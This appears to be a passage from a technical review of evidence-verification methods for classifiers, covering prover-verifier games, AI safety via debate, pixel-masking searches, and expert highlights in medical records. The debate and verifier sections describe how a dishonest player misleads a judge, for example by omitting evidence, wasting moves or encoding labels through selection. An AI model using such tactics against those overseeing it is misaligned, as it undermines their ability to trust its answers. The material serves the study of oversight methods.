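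| Training | "Yes" images accepted | "No" images rejected, new prover | "No" images rejected, optimised messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an adversary | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Cooperative only | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Anil and colleagues call the figures for "no" images both "precision" and "specificity", but only "specificity" makes sense, since a verifier that accepts every "yes" image can't have a precision of zero. The cooperative verifier had apparently learned to accept whatever the prover sent, and the new prover got it to accept every "no" image. The test shows that the method can work on tiny images with an obvious right place to look, but not that it would find the decisive patch in a scan.

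### Two players reveal pixels to a judge

In the Merlin-Arthur game, the predictor sees one selector's evidence at a time, whereas the judge in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sees evidence from both sides together. The judge was a network trained to recognise digits from a few random non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six such pixels and 48.2% with four.

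In each game, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time, and the judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. Both players could see the whole image and test many moves on the judge. They couldn't agree on a code with the judge, because its training had finished before the game began.

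| Pixels | Random pixels | Debate, lie fixed in advance | Debate, lie free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

When the liar had to name a false digit in advance, Irving and colleagues played nine games for each image, one for each false digit, and counted the image as a loss if any lie succeeded. The improvement therefore came from letting the honest player choose pixels that counted against one particular lie, not from giving the judge only two digits to choose from. When the liar could switch to a different false digit during the game, the honest player had to guard against all nine at once, and the gain was smaller.

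Successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. Players could easily convince the judge that a 5 was an 8, or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could not reveal black pixels, which show where ink is absent. A 5 lacks part of the outline of an 8, so the best evidence against "8" is a black pixel where an 8 would have ink.

A longer debate could in principle settle whether something is absent with very little evidence. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some limit, and the same method would work for dividing cells. Suppose one player claims that 1,024 patches of tissue contain nine dividing cells, and the other disagrees. The first player states how many are in each half, and the second says which count is wrong. They repeat this within the disputed half, and after ten rounds one patch remains for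 the judge to inspect. For the label "tumour-free", the opponent would only have to show one patch with tumour. If it couldn't, the label would stand without the judge seeing all 1,024 patches. The justification would depend on how good the opponent was at finding tumours.

### When revealing features favours the truth

A debate of this kind can fail if the judge draws the wrong conclusion from what the players leave out. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a simplified version in which each player may reveal N features of the input. The judge knows how common each combination of features is, but treats the revealed features as if the players had not chosen them strategically.

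The honest player wins if the answer depends on at most N features, because either player can reveal all of them alone, but if it depends on N + 1, the debate can lead to a completely wrong answer in the worst case.

Suppose two players debate whether ten patches are all normal. Each patch has a 50% chance of being abnormal, and each player may reveal three. All ten are in fact normal. The honest player shows three normal patches, and the liar shows irrelevant parts of the image. The judge calculates a 0.5⁷, or 0.8%, chance that the other seven are all normal, and sides with the liar. A better judge would reason that the liar would have shown an abnormal patch if one existed. Kovařík and Carey describe two other ways a debate can fail. If the label depends on the parity of the features, the judge's estimate stays at 50% until the last relevant feature is revealed. A liar can also waste the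 honest player's moves by raising minor doubts that each take a move to answer.

Debate works better when each feature is separate evidence. Each revealed feature then changes the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no") by its own fixed amount, and each player does best by revealing the strongest evidence first. The judge's remaining error depends on the evidence neither player had time to show.

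A short debate favours evidence concentrated in one place. Suppose a scan has one striking sign of disease, worth +3 in log-odds, and ten faint signs of health, worth −0.5 each. If the two labels were equally likely beforehand, all the evidence together gives a 12% probability of disease. If each player can reveal only one sign, the judge sees +3 and −0.5 and arrives at 92%. The debate can therefore mislead the judge when the evidence for the correct label is spread across many features, even if both players reveal true features and play perfectly.

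Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order of play changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not a reliable way to find the truth. In the digit game with six pixels and a fixed lie, the honest player won 87.4% of games when moving first and 90.4% when moving second. With four pixels and a changeable lie, the figures were 51.0% and 68.4%, so by this measure the second version was much less trustworthy.

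### Replacing pixels with concepts

The original Merlin-Arthur classifier does not work well on large photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2026) replaces the pixels with a list of concepts. For ordinary photographs, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scores how well the photograph fits each word in a fixed vocabulary. The two selectors choose 32 of these scores to send to the predictor.

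The table gives completeness (the share of inputs labelled correctly with the honest selector) and soundness (the share on which the dishonest selector fails to get a false label). CIFAR-100 and ImageNet contain photographs in 100 and 1,000 classes, and COCOLogic uses rules about which objects appear together. The standard network is a ResNet-50 that sees the whole image.

| Dataset | Standard network, accuracy | Pixel version, completeness / soundness | Concept version, completeness / soundness |
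|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 15.3% / 96.3% | 83.3% / 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 35.1% / 99.7% | 67.0% / 99.9% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 42.6% / 97.7% | 75.4% / 97.9% |

Soundness alone means little. A predictor that always answered "don't know" would have 100% soundness and zero completeness, and the pixel version came fairly close to that on CIFAR-100. The concept version did well on both measures, although it was nine points less accurate than the standard network on ImageNet.

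Concepts are easier to read than scattered pixels, but they do not locate the evidence in the image. CLIP calculates the score for "mug" from the whole photograph, so the rationale does not show where the mug is or whether the score came from the mug at all. This is a serious drawback for a radiologist who wants to check one patch. On artificial scenes of simple shapes, the method used concepts tied to single objects, which partly avoids the problem.

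The bound on precision is also harder to use here. *Neural Concept Verifier* acknowledges that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data. Precision can't be measured directly with CLIP scores, because two photographs almost never have exactly the same scores. The high soundness figures are therefore evidence that one trained adversary usually failed, but they don't prove that the chosen concepts justify the labels.

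### Shortcuts already in the data

All of these games can expose a code that the players invent, because the code stops working when a dishonest player uses it on the wrong class. However, they can miss a shortcut that is already in the data. In the skin-clinic example, 360 of the 400 photographs with a ruler showed melanoma. If the clinic also has 960 photographs of harmless moles without a ruler, the dishonest selector can select a ruler in only 40 of the 1,000 harmless cases. The predictor can therefore accept the ruler as evidence of melanoma and still have a soundness error of 4%.

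The bound would be correct for that clinic's photographs but would not apply to a clinic with other habits. The same goes for a mark that identifies one hospital's scanner. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a version of the bound for biased samples, in which each rationale is either informative or misrepresented in the data. An expert who sees the ruler highlighted could tell which it is, but could miss a subtle texture.

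*Neural Concept Verifier* includes a direct test on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of artificial scenes with three classes. An irrelevant property, such as the colour of a cube, was correlated with a particular class in the training images but not in the test images. The baseline was a similar network that used the same concepts without the game.

| Training images without the shortcut | Accuracy on test images, without the game | Accuracy on test images, with the game |
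|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 94.2% |
| 1% (105 images) | 94.8% | 97.1% |
| 5% (525 images) | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| 20% (2,100 images) | 98.1% | 98.8% |

Without such images, the game gave no advantage on the three-class set, although it was 1.5 points ahead on a harder set with seven classes. With only 105 of them, it was 2.3 points ahead on the three-class set. This is probably because the dishonest selector can use the shortcut to mislead the predictor only in an image where the shortcut appears with the wrong class. At the skin clinic, a few photographs of harmless moles with rulers could serve the same purpose, but someone would first have to suspect that the ruler was a shortcut.

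## Masking experiments on trained image classifiers

An ordinary image classifier uses the whole image, so its design doesn't show which part was enough for its answer. Researchers can find out by masking some of the pixels and testing whether the model still gives the same label. Such experiments have found very small sets of pixels that are enough, many of which mean nothing to a person. It is harder to tell whether these pixels are real evidence for the label or whether the search found them because the model reacts oddly to masked images.

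### Searching for a sufficient input subset

A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels or words that keeps a trained model's confidence above a set threshold when all else is masked. Carter and colleagues mask a pixel by replacing it with its average value in the dataset. Their search has four steps:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and record the model's confidence without it.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss hurts the confidence least.
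3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until every pixel is masked.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches the threshold.

For example, suppose a classifier labels an image of four patches with a confidence of 0.97, and the threshold is 0.90. The search masks patch D first, which leaves the confidence at 0.97, then C (0.95), B (0.80) and A (0.10). It then restores A, which raises the confidence to 0.80, and B, which raises it to 0.95. This is above the threshold, so A and B are the sufficient input subset.

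The search masks every pixel before restoring any because the confidence can fall below the threshold and later recover, so stopping at the first fall could miss a smaller set. To find more subsets, the program masks each one it finds and searches the remaining pixels, until those pixels can no longer bring the confidence up to the threshold. If the model's confidence reaches the threshold on a fully masked image, the search returns nothing.

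Removing any single pixel from the resulting set brings the confidence below the threshold. A smaller set may still exist, because the search never revisits a pixel it has masked.

For an image of p pixels, finding one subset takes about p²/2 runs of the model, or about 525,000 runs for a 32 by 32 image and 4 billion for a 299 by 299 image. A later paper, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021), therefore introduced a faster version. It uses the gradient to estimate how masking each pixel would change the confidence, then masks 100 pixels at a time. The larger image then needs about 900 gradient calculations, and the program can process 32 images in one or two minutes. It still checks that each final subset reaches the threshold, but the subsets may be larger than those the slow search would find.

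### Five per cent of the pixels

Carter and colleagues ran the slow search on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as ships, birds and aeroplanes. For each photograph, they kept the 5% of pixels that the search masked last, about 51 of 1,024, and set the others to zero. The table gives results for ResNet18, a standard network. The last column is for new networks trained on images masked the same way.

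| Test images | Network trained on full images | Networks trained on masked images |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | 95.2% | – |
| Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% | 51.3% |

The original network was slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images, with an average sufficiency drop of −0.016. But four people who tried to classify 100 of these images were right only 19.2% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with 50%. People get about 94% right on full CIFAR-10 images.

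Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to a person. Overfitting, where a model learns chance features of its training images, lowers accuracy on new images from the same source. Overinterpretation does not necessarily lower that accuracy, because the meaningless pattern may occur in the test images too.

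The search picks pixels that preserve the network's own answer, whether or not that answer is right, so a successful search will nearly reproduce the network's usual accuracy. This makes the score of 94.8% less surprising. The score of 10.1% on random pixels understates how much information those pixels carry about the class, since new networks trained on random pixels reached 51.3%. The original network could not use that information, probably because it had never seen an image with 95% of the pixels missing.

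The selected pixels also worked poorly for other networks trained on full images. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting values, classified 25.8% of the images correctly from these pixels. Networks of two other designs scored 27.5% and 29.2%. Carter and colleagues conclude that many different patterns in the data can support the same label, and that each network learns its own. The search may instead have found masks that one particular network happens to react to strongly.

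### Borders, bamboo and sky

Carter and colleagues applied the faster search to Inception v3, an older network, using ImageNet images. On average, 9.1% of the pixels were enough to keep the network's confidence at 90% or more. Many of those pixels lay near the borders of the photograph, away from the object. For a pizza, the subset followed the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda it included bamboo, and for a traffic light it consisted of sky.

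Carter and colleagues take the border pixels as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, but the location of the pixels depends partly on the search. On CIFAR-10, they found that the faster version of the search also favoured the edges, while the slow one generally did not. One network's subsets did cluster along the bottom border under the slow search, but they moved towards the centre when the program broke ties at random. Each of these subsets is enough for the model to assign its label, but their positions can't show that the network ignored the pizza when it saw the whole photograph.

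### Larger subsets from ensembles and dropout

Carter and colleagues tested two ways to reduce overinterpretation. An ensemble that averaged five ResNet18 networks raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1% and needed larger pixel subsets than the individual networks did. Input dropout, which sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero during training and testing, also led to larger subsets. It lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with added noise, blur and other damage.

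The paper counts larger subsets as an improvement because people recognised more images when they saw more pixels. This evidence is indirect, since those people saw pixels selected for single networks, not for an ensemble. An ensemble's subset may be larger only because it has to work for five networks at once. The gain on damaged images is better evidence that dropout helps, though it doesn't show that the network now uses parts a person would recognise.

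### Do the selected pixels carry the label?

The main argument that the selected pixels are valid signals is that new networks trained on them, with the true labels, did nearly as well on new images as networks trained on full images. A quirk of the first network could not produce this result by itself, because the new networks had to learn something that predicts the label.

However, they could have learned it from the choice of pixels, because the search uses the first network's prediction to select pixels in both training and test images. Encoding by selection can occur in this setting, although here nobody trained the selector to send a code.

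The scores of the new networks fit this explanation. Carter and colleagues also trained each design on pixels selected for a different one:

| Pixels selected for | New network | Accuracy on those pixels | Same design, full images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | ResNet18 | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| ResNet20 | VGG16 | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| ResNet18 | ResNet20 | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | VGG16 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
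| VGG16 | ResNet20 | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| VGG16 | ResNet18 | 92.6% | 95.2% |

ResNet20 does better on 5% of the pixels than on whole images if those pixels were selected using ResNet18, a more accurate network. ResNet18 does worse than usual on pixels selected using ResNet20. In the first four rows, the accuracy is almost exactly that of the network used for the selection (92.5% for ResNet20 and 94.8% for ResNet18). The new networks seem to have learned to recover that network's answer.

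Carter and colleagues read the same results as evidence that the signals are not specific to one design. Both readings may be partly right. The search could keep the blue pixels of a ship's background and remove everything that suggests a bird. The colours would then be real evidence, but the selection would make them look much more decisive than they are. The table can't separate the effect of the pixels' colours from the effect of their positions.

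### Leakage through the shape of the mask

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how much the positions of important pixels alone reveal about an image's class. They ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images with several gradient-based methods and made masks that marked the most important ones. They then trained a network on the masks, without the images' colours. With the most revealing masks, it classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

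Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image, and let I stand for the information, in bits, that one gives about another. Rong and colleagues split the information in the masked image into three terms:

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term is the information that the visible pixels give someone who already knows the mask, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information that the mask adds for someone who has already seen the masked image. If every masked pixel is the same grey, anyone can identify the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and the information in the mask's shape is counted in full.

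In an example adapted from theirs, an object lies in the left or right half of an image with equal probability, and the label is the side. A program covers the object with a grey patch. The visible background gives no information about the side, but the position of the patch reveals the whole label, which is one bit. A network retrained on the covered images would score 100% with the object hidden.

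The 80% result from Rong and colleagues shows that masks can contain most of the information about the label on the same collection of photographs. It can't be applied directly to the work of Carter and colleagues, because Rong and colleagues did not use sufficient input subsets. A direct test would train a network on the shapes of the masks from the sufficient-subset search, with no colours.

Rong and colleagues hide the shape of the mask by filling each masked pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Their method, ROAD (remove and debias), uses this filling to compare ways of ranking pixels by importance. A good ranking should do well in two tests, one that removes the most important pixels first and one that removes the least important first. With a fixed filling colour, the two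 tests showed almost no agreement on the order of eight ranking methods (a correlation of −0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61.

Some leakage may remain. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring a map of important pixels usually improves its ROAD score, although blurring can't add information about the model. The shape of the mask therefore still affects the result. Researchers still use ROAD as a check against leakage, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

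### Masked images are unlike anything in training

The masking itself can also change a network's predictions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and classified them with ResNet-50, a common network. When half of each image was missing, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares somewhat resembles. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and with a quarter of the image missing, most new predictions had little relation to the original ones.

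Testing explanations by removing parts of an image can make a useful explanation look no better than a random one. Jain, Salman and colleagues used LIME to rank the patches of each image, then removed the top-ranked patches to see how many it took to change ResNet-50's answer. They used rankings made for that network, for a second copy of it and for a network of a different design. Removing patches in any of these orders changed the answer at about the same rate as removing them in a random order.

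Masking can also make a subset of pixels look sufficient when the pattern of missing pixels is what produces the label. If some patterns push a network towards "crossword puzzle", others may push it towards "ship", and a search that tries half a million masks per image could find them. That would explain why a second copy of the same network did so poorly on the selected pixels.

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which trains a new network on masked images so that they are familiar to it. But as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains, the mask itself can then reveal the label. Jain, Salman and colleagues avoid this by blacking out random patches during training. They also test vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, because some patches can be left out. With patches left out, the transformer mostly kept its original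 answer or gave a related one, and its own LIME rankings now clearly beat random ones.

| Control | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the selected pixels | Masked images become familiar | The new network can read the label from the selection |
| Retrain with random masks | Masked images become familiar, and training masks say nothing about the label | The result is about a new network, not the original |
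| Leave patches out of a transformer | No filling colour is needed | Each remaining patch still carries its position, so a selection can reveal the label |
| Fill in from neighbouring pixels | The mask is harder to detect | Its shape still has some effect |

None of these controls suits every purpose. An engineer studying a classifier already in use can't replace it with a retrained one. Filling in masked pixels from their neighbours works poorly when 95% of the image is masked, because most masked pixels then have no unmasked neighbours.

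### Minimal sets in fifteen networks

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compares minimal pixel sets across 15 ImageNet networks of five kinds, using 1,000 images. Its search tool, ReX, splits an image into four parts and covers different combinations of them. It assigns credit to the parts that preserve the network's top label, splits those parts further, and repeats the process from other random starting points. It then adds pixels in order of credit until the original label returns.

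| Network | Average share of the image needed |
|---|---|
| ConvNext-V2 Huge v1 | 5.0% |
| EVA Giant | 5.4% |
| ViT Large | 9.9% |
| ResNet152-D | 13.4% |
| Inception V3 | 23.9% |

The sets also lay in different places. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap by dividing twice the number of shared pixels by the combined size of the two sets, so 1 means identical sets. Between the best networks of each kind, the average overlap ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Random sets of similar sizes would overlap by about 0.08 at both ends of that range, so the networks' sets overlapped more than chance would predict, but not by much. In a photograph of a seashell, one network's set shared no pixels with another's.

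Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. Another explanation they offer is that networks with large sets cope badly with masked images and need more of the original to give a sensible answer. The size of the set doesn't show whether a network needs little evidence or tolerates masking well.

The sizes also depend on the method. Inception v3 needed 23.9% of the image with ReX, which required only the same top answer, but 9.1% in the experiment by Carter and colleagues, who required 90% confidence. ReX's easier requirement should produce smaller sets, so the difference probably comes from the search and the choice of images. Both figures are upper limits on the size of the smallest possible set. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified images, whereas Kelly and colleagues found sets larger by 2.6% of the image, so a small set does not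 reliably indicate that the label is wrong.

One image can have several minimal sets, and ReX reports the one with the most credit. Another tool, SAG, divides the image into a grid and searches for many minimal combinations of patches. For popular ImageNet networks, an image has about 7 to 13 such combinations on average, even when any two can share at most half their patches.

The methods also use different criteria for "enough". SAG accepts a combination if the model keeps a chosen fraction of its original confidence. Kelly and colleagues object that another label may then score higher. For example, if the original confidence was 0.30 and a combination gives 0.27, SAG may accept it even though another class now has 0.40. ReX avoids this by requiring the original label to remain on top, but with 1,000 classes the top label may have a very low probability, so the original confidence may not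 be preserved.

### Minimising over internal units

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) switches off units near the network's final layer instead of masking pixels. In a convolutional network such as ResNet, a unit is a feature map, a grid showing where in the image the network responds to one learned pattern. In a vision transformer, a unit is the internal representation of one image patch.

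Their search comes from software debugging, where programmers cut down an input that crashes a program until only the part that causes the crash remains. Suppose a network has eight units and needs only units 2 and 4 to give its answer. The search switches off units 5 to 8 together and discards them because the answer stays the same. Switching off either half of the remaining four changes the answer, so the search tests those units one at a time and discards 1 and then 3. It stops when removing any single unit would change the answer. A weighted sum of the remaining units becomes a heat map over the image.

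Khadka and colleagues argue that zero is a natural value for a switched-off unit, whereas no colour is natural for a missing pixel. Masking units instead of pixels avoids crossword patterns in the image, but the guarantee then covers the units, not the pixels. Unlike the patch features in a BagNet, a late feature map in an ordinary network can depend on much of the image. If the heat map highlights a patch of lung, masking everything else in the image may therefore change the network's answer.

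On 1,000 chest X-rays, the heat maps overlapped radiologists' boxes more than those of seven similar methods did (an overlap score of 0.263 against 0.181 for the next best, where 1 is perfect). This supports the maps' plausibility but does not test whether the highlighted pixels are enough to produce the model's label.

### Why masking can't establish the true label

A masking experiment compares two predictions from the same model, so it can't measure precision. In the pizza photograph, the edge of the plate and the table were enough for 90% confidence, but they would be poor evidence of pizza in a restaurant that serves everything on round plates.

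Retraining a network on masked images with their true labels comes closer to measuring whether the visible pixels are sufficient for the label. With random masks, the new network's accuracy reflects the information in those pixels. For example, accuracy was 51.3% when a random 5% of each CIFAR-10 image was visible. If the masks are chosen by searching a trained classifier, the accuracy also reflects that classifier's answer. Even with random masks, the result is an average over a dataset and doesn't measure the precision of any one patch.

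Masking is more useful for finding shortcuts, such as the ruler in the skin-clinic example. But a search that returns only pixels from the mole doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the ruler may be a second sufficient set, which a search that stops after the first would miss.

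## Medical records compared with experts' highlights

An expert can mark the exact words in a written record that justify a diagnosis, and researchers can compare those words with the evidence a model uses. This only works if the record contains such words.

### How often the record states the diagnosis

Reynolds, Hickson and colleagues (2014), in *A descriptive exploratory study of how admissions caused by medication-related harm*, studied patients admitted to a London hospital because of side effects, errors with medicines or failure to take them as prescribed. Pharmacists reviewed 1,237 new patients and flagged suspected cases, and the medical teams later confirmed 64. Reynolds and colleagues then searched each record for a statement of the diagnosis. They called a statement explicit if it was unambiguous, such as "main condition: lithium toxicity", and implicit if it was open to interpretation.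 For example, a letter might mention a fall and, further down, include the words "bisoprolol stopped". A reader who connects the two passages could infer that bisoprolol, a blood-pressure drug, caused the fall.

The discharge letters, which go to the patient's family doctor, contained an explicit diagnosis for 38 of the 64 patients and an implicit one for 21. The other five letters had none.

The hospital's coders had given these patients 475 codes from ICD-10, the successor to ICD-9, but only six patients had a code for harm from medicines. Of the 58 without one, 33 had an explicit diagnosis in the discharge letter, 21 had an implicit one and 4 had none. So for most of the 58, a sentence in the letter would have justified the missing code.

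If a classifier were trained on hospital codes, 33 of the 38 letters with an explicit diagnosis would be labelled "no harm from medicines". Measured against the codes, an explicit statement would have a precision of 5/38, or 13%, even though the medical team had confirmed the diagnosis in every case. These letters can't be used to estimate the true precision of such statements, because they all come from confirmed cases.

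The line between explicit and implicit is also uncertain. A second pharmacist classified 180 statements from nine patients, and the agreement with the first classification was 0.5, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some statements were in odd places, such as a section of the letter meant for information booklets, where the family doctor could easily miss them.

Harm from medicines is a difficult label because it involves deciding what caused the harm. This was also a small study of one hospital. The organ where a cancer began should be easier to find in a pathology report.

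### Fourteen words from a cancer report

Metzner and colleagues used 128,649 pathology reports from cancer registries in New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah, each labelled with one of 69 primary sites. Specialists had made 99,125 highlights in these reports, covering about 4% of the words on average. About 90% of the highlighted training reports had only one highlight, so the specialist usually considered one passage enough.

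About 35% of the highlights had five words or fewer, but length varied by cancer. Half of the prostate highlights had only one or two words, compared with 13% of the breast highlights.

These reports are not a random sample. The registries use a program to code reports automatically, and specialists check about a tenth of those it codes with enough confidence. A specialist who disagrees with the program's top suggestion enters the right site and highlights the text that supports it, or writes a comment if the report contains no such text. Metzner and colleagues left out the reports with comments, so their data can't show how often a pathology report doesn't state the site.

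They trained two language models on three versions of the reports and tested every model on full reports. One was a standard network pretrained on medical text, and the other added a layer that weighs phrases as well as single words. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the sites, so a rare cancer counts as much as a common one.

| Training text | Standard model, accuracy | Phrase model, accuracy | Standard model, macro F1 | Phrase model, macro F1 |
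|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights only | 0.801 | 0.780 | 0.437 | 0.426 |
| Reports with the highlights removed | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.553 | 0.579 |
| Full reports | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.567 | 0.597 |

Metzner and colleagues conclude that models need a broad range of information from a report, and that the words an expert finds crucial may matter less to a model. Both conclusions may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for them.

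The models trained on highlights learned from fragments averaging 14 words but were tested on reports averaging 549 words. This mismatch, the reverse of the problem with masked images, may partly explain their lower scores. Jain and colleagues both trained and tested a classifier on excerpts from abstracts of clinical trials, and its score dropped little. A fairer test of the cancer highlights would also test the models on highlights, which is possible because 2,446 of the test reports have one.

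Even with this handicap, the models trained on highlights were correct about 80% of the time. A model that always answered "breast", the most common site, would be correct for about 29% of the training reports. The models therefore learned a great deal from the highlights about which words go with which cancer.

The models trained without the highlights did almost as well as those trained on full reports, but this doesn't show that models don't use the experts' words. Metzner and colleagues no longer had the highlights' positions, so they deleted each highlight's exact wording wherever it occurred in the report. If the highlight was "adenocarcinoma of the stomach", the heading "gastrectomy" and a later mention of "gastric mucosa" would remain. A model could also learn the word "stomach" from other reports where the specialist had highlighted something else.

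The models' attention fits this explanation. In the test reports, models trained with the highlights removed gave high attention weights to about as many highlighted words as models trained on full reports did, so they had still learned the importance of such words.

### More highlights or more reports

Metzner and colleagues also tested whether highlights are worth collecting as extra training data. They added either the highlights or the same number of new labelled reports to the original 87,252 training reports.

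| Added to the training reports | Standard model, accuracy | Phrase model, accuracy | Standard model, macro F1 | Phrase model, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| 96,679 highlights | 0.888 | 0.904 | 0.571 | 0.617 |
| 96,679 reports | 0.903 | 0.908 | 0.611 | 0.625 |

The extra reports helped more than the highlights on every measure. This is unsurprising, since a highlight repeats a few words the model has already seen, while a new report adds several hundred words about a different case. The comparison doesn't account for annotation time. A specialist who has just read a report to correct its label can probably add a highlight quickly, but would have to read a new report in full. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal, but agree that marking the label and the highlight together makes the best use of annotators'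 effort.

Adding a small number of highlights had erratic effects. With 100 extra thyroid highlights, the standard model's F1 for thyroid cancer rose from 0 to 0.226, but with 1,000 it was only 0.089. For stomach cancer, 1,000 highlights lowered F1 from 0.789 to 0.766.

One possible reason is that some highlights were poor, so Metzner and colleagues tried keeping only those that were sufficient for a model. The mildest filter, which removed about 3% of the highlights, raised the standard model's macro F1 from 0.571 to 0.586. A stricter one lowered the phrase model's score from 0.617 to 0.610. They also found that highlights for common cancers were more sufficient than those for rare ones. They think this is probably because the model is more confident about cancers it has seen often, and they doubt that specialists mark common cancers better.

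### What the surrounding text does to the score

Kamp and colleagues studied what the sufficiency drop measures, using six non-medical datasets. The tasks included judging film reviews, detecting hate speech and deciding whether a sentence contains an argument. The researchers fine-tuned four language models of similar size (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) and measured the drop on the true label.

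Two of the models were more accurate on inputs with large drops. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a small drop indicated strong evidence. They compared the tenth of inputs with the largest drops to the tenth with the smallest, using models they had trained to attend to the marked words. On the task where this training had helped each model most, accuracy was higher on the inputs with the largest drops by 62 percentage points for BERT and 75 for GPT-Neo. The difference was only 9 points for Pythia and 1 point for ModernBERT.

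Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. The true label's probability can't drop by more than its value on the full input, so a large drop is possible only when the model is fairly confident of the right answer. For example, a model that gives the true label a probability of 0.10 on the full input is wrong, and the drop can't be more than 0.10.

Kamp and colleagues conclude that the drop mainly reflects how the surrounding text affects the prediction, and suggest calling it "contextual impact" instead of "sufficiency". Suppose two pathology reports both contain the line "primary site: stomach", and the classifier gives "stomach" a probability of 0.75 based on that line alone.

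| Rest of the report | Full report | Line alone | Sufficiency drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the stomach again | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Describes an earlier colon cancer | 0.55 | 0.75 | −0.20 |

The line is equally strong evidence in both reports, but it looks much more sufficient in the second because the rest of that report is evidence against the label. Comparing the drop with the drop for a blank page doesn't fix this, since that calculation also starts from the probability on the full report.

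The drop is still useful for ranking two rationales for the same input and model. The probability on the full input is the same for both, so the model must give the label a higher probability when given only the rationale with the smaller drop. A drop of 0.15 is much less informative without such a comparison. The same human rationales had mostly positive average drops with BERT and mostly negative ones with ModernBERT, so no single threshold, such as 0.10, could mark a good rationale for every model.

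The score also depends on how much of the text people mark. Several people marked each text in the hate-speech data, and for all four models the drop was smaller when the rationale contained every word that anyone had marked than when it contained only the words that everyone had marked. A longer rationale leaves out less of the text, so its score tends to be closer to the full input's.

### Evidence for diagnosis codes

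After a hospital stay, coders assign codes for the patient's diagnoses and procedures, which helps determine what the hospital is paid. The American version of ICD-10 has about 69,000 diagnosis codes. Software that suggests codes is also supposed to show the supporting text for each one, so that a coder can check the code without rereading the chart.

Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) made *MDACE*, the first public dataset for testing this. They hired professional medical coders to code 302 intensive care charts from a Boston hospital and mark the evidence for each code. The marked passages, such as "hypertension" or "former smoker", average only about two words.

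One team marked enough evidence to justify each code, as coders normally do. Another team, which specialised in billing for doctors' services, tried to mark all the evidence in 52 of the charts. That averages about 1.2 passages per code for the first team and 3.4 for the second. The teams followed different coding rules, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a chart often repeats the evidence for a code.

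Coders often marked different passages when they worked independently. In each team, two coders marked the same three charts, and Cheng and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.53 for the team that marked enough evidence and 0.24 for the team that marked all of it. The coders differed partly because they chose the same words in different places. They also disagreed on whether to include codes that don't affect billing, and one coder in the second team had little experience.

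The coders then reviewed each other's marks, and a supervisor settled any remaining disagreements. Agreement rose to 0.97 and 0.96. *Code Like Humans* (2025), which uses these charts to test a coding system built from several language-model agents, cites these figures as high agreement. They show that coders usually accept each other's evidence after discussion, but they don't measure how often two coders would independently choose the same passage.

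Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, compared the two teams on the notes both had marked, which contained 331 matching codes. If the second team had marked everything, its evidence would include all of the first team's. It did for only 55 of the 331 codes. The test was strict, so small differences in where a passage began or ended may account for some of the failures.

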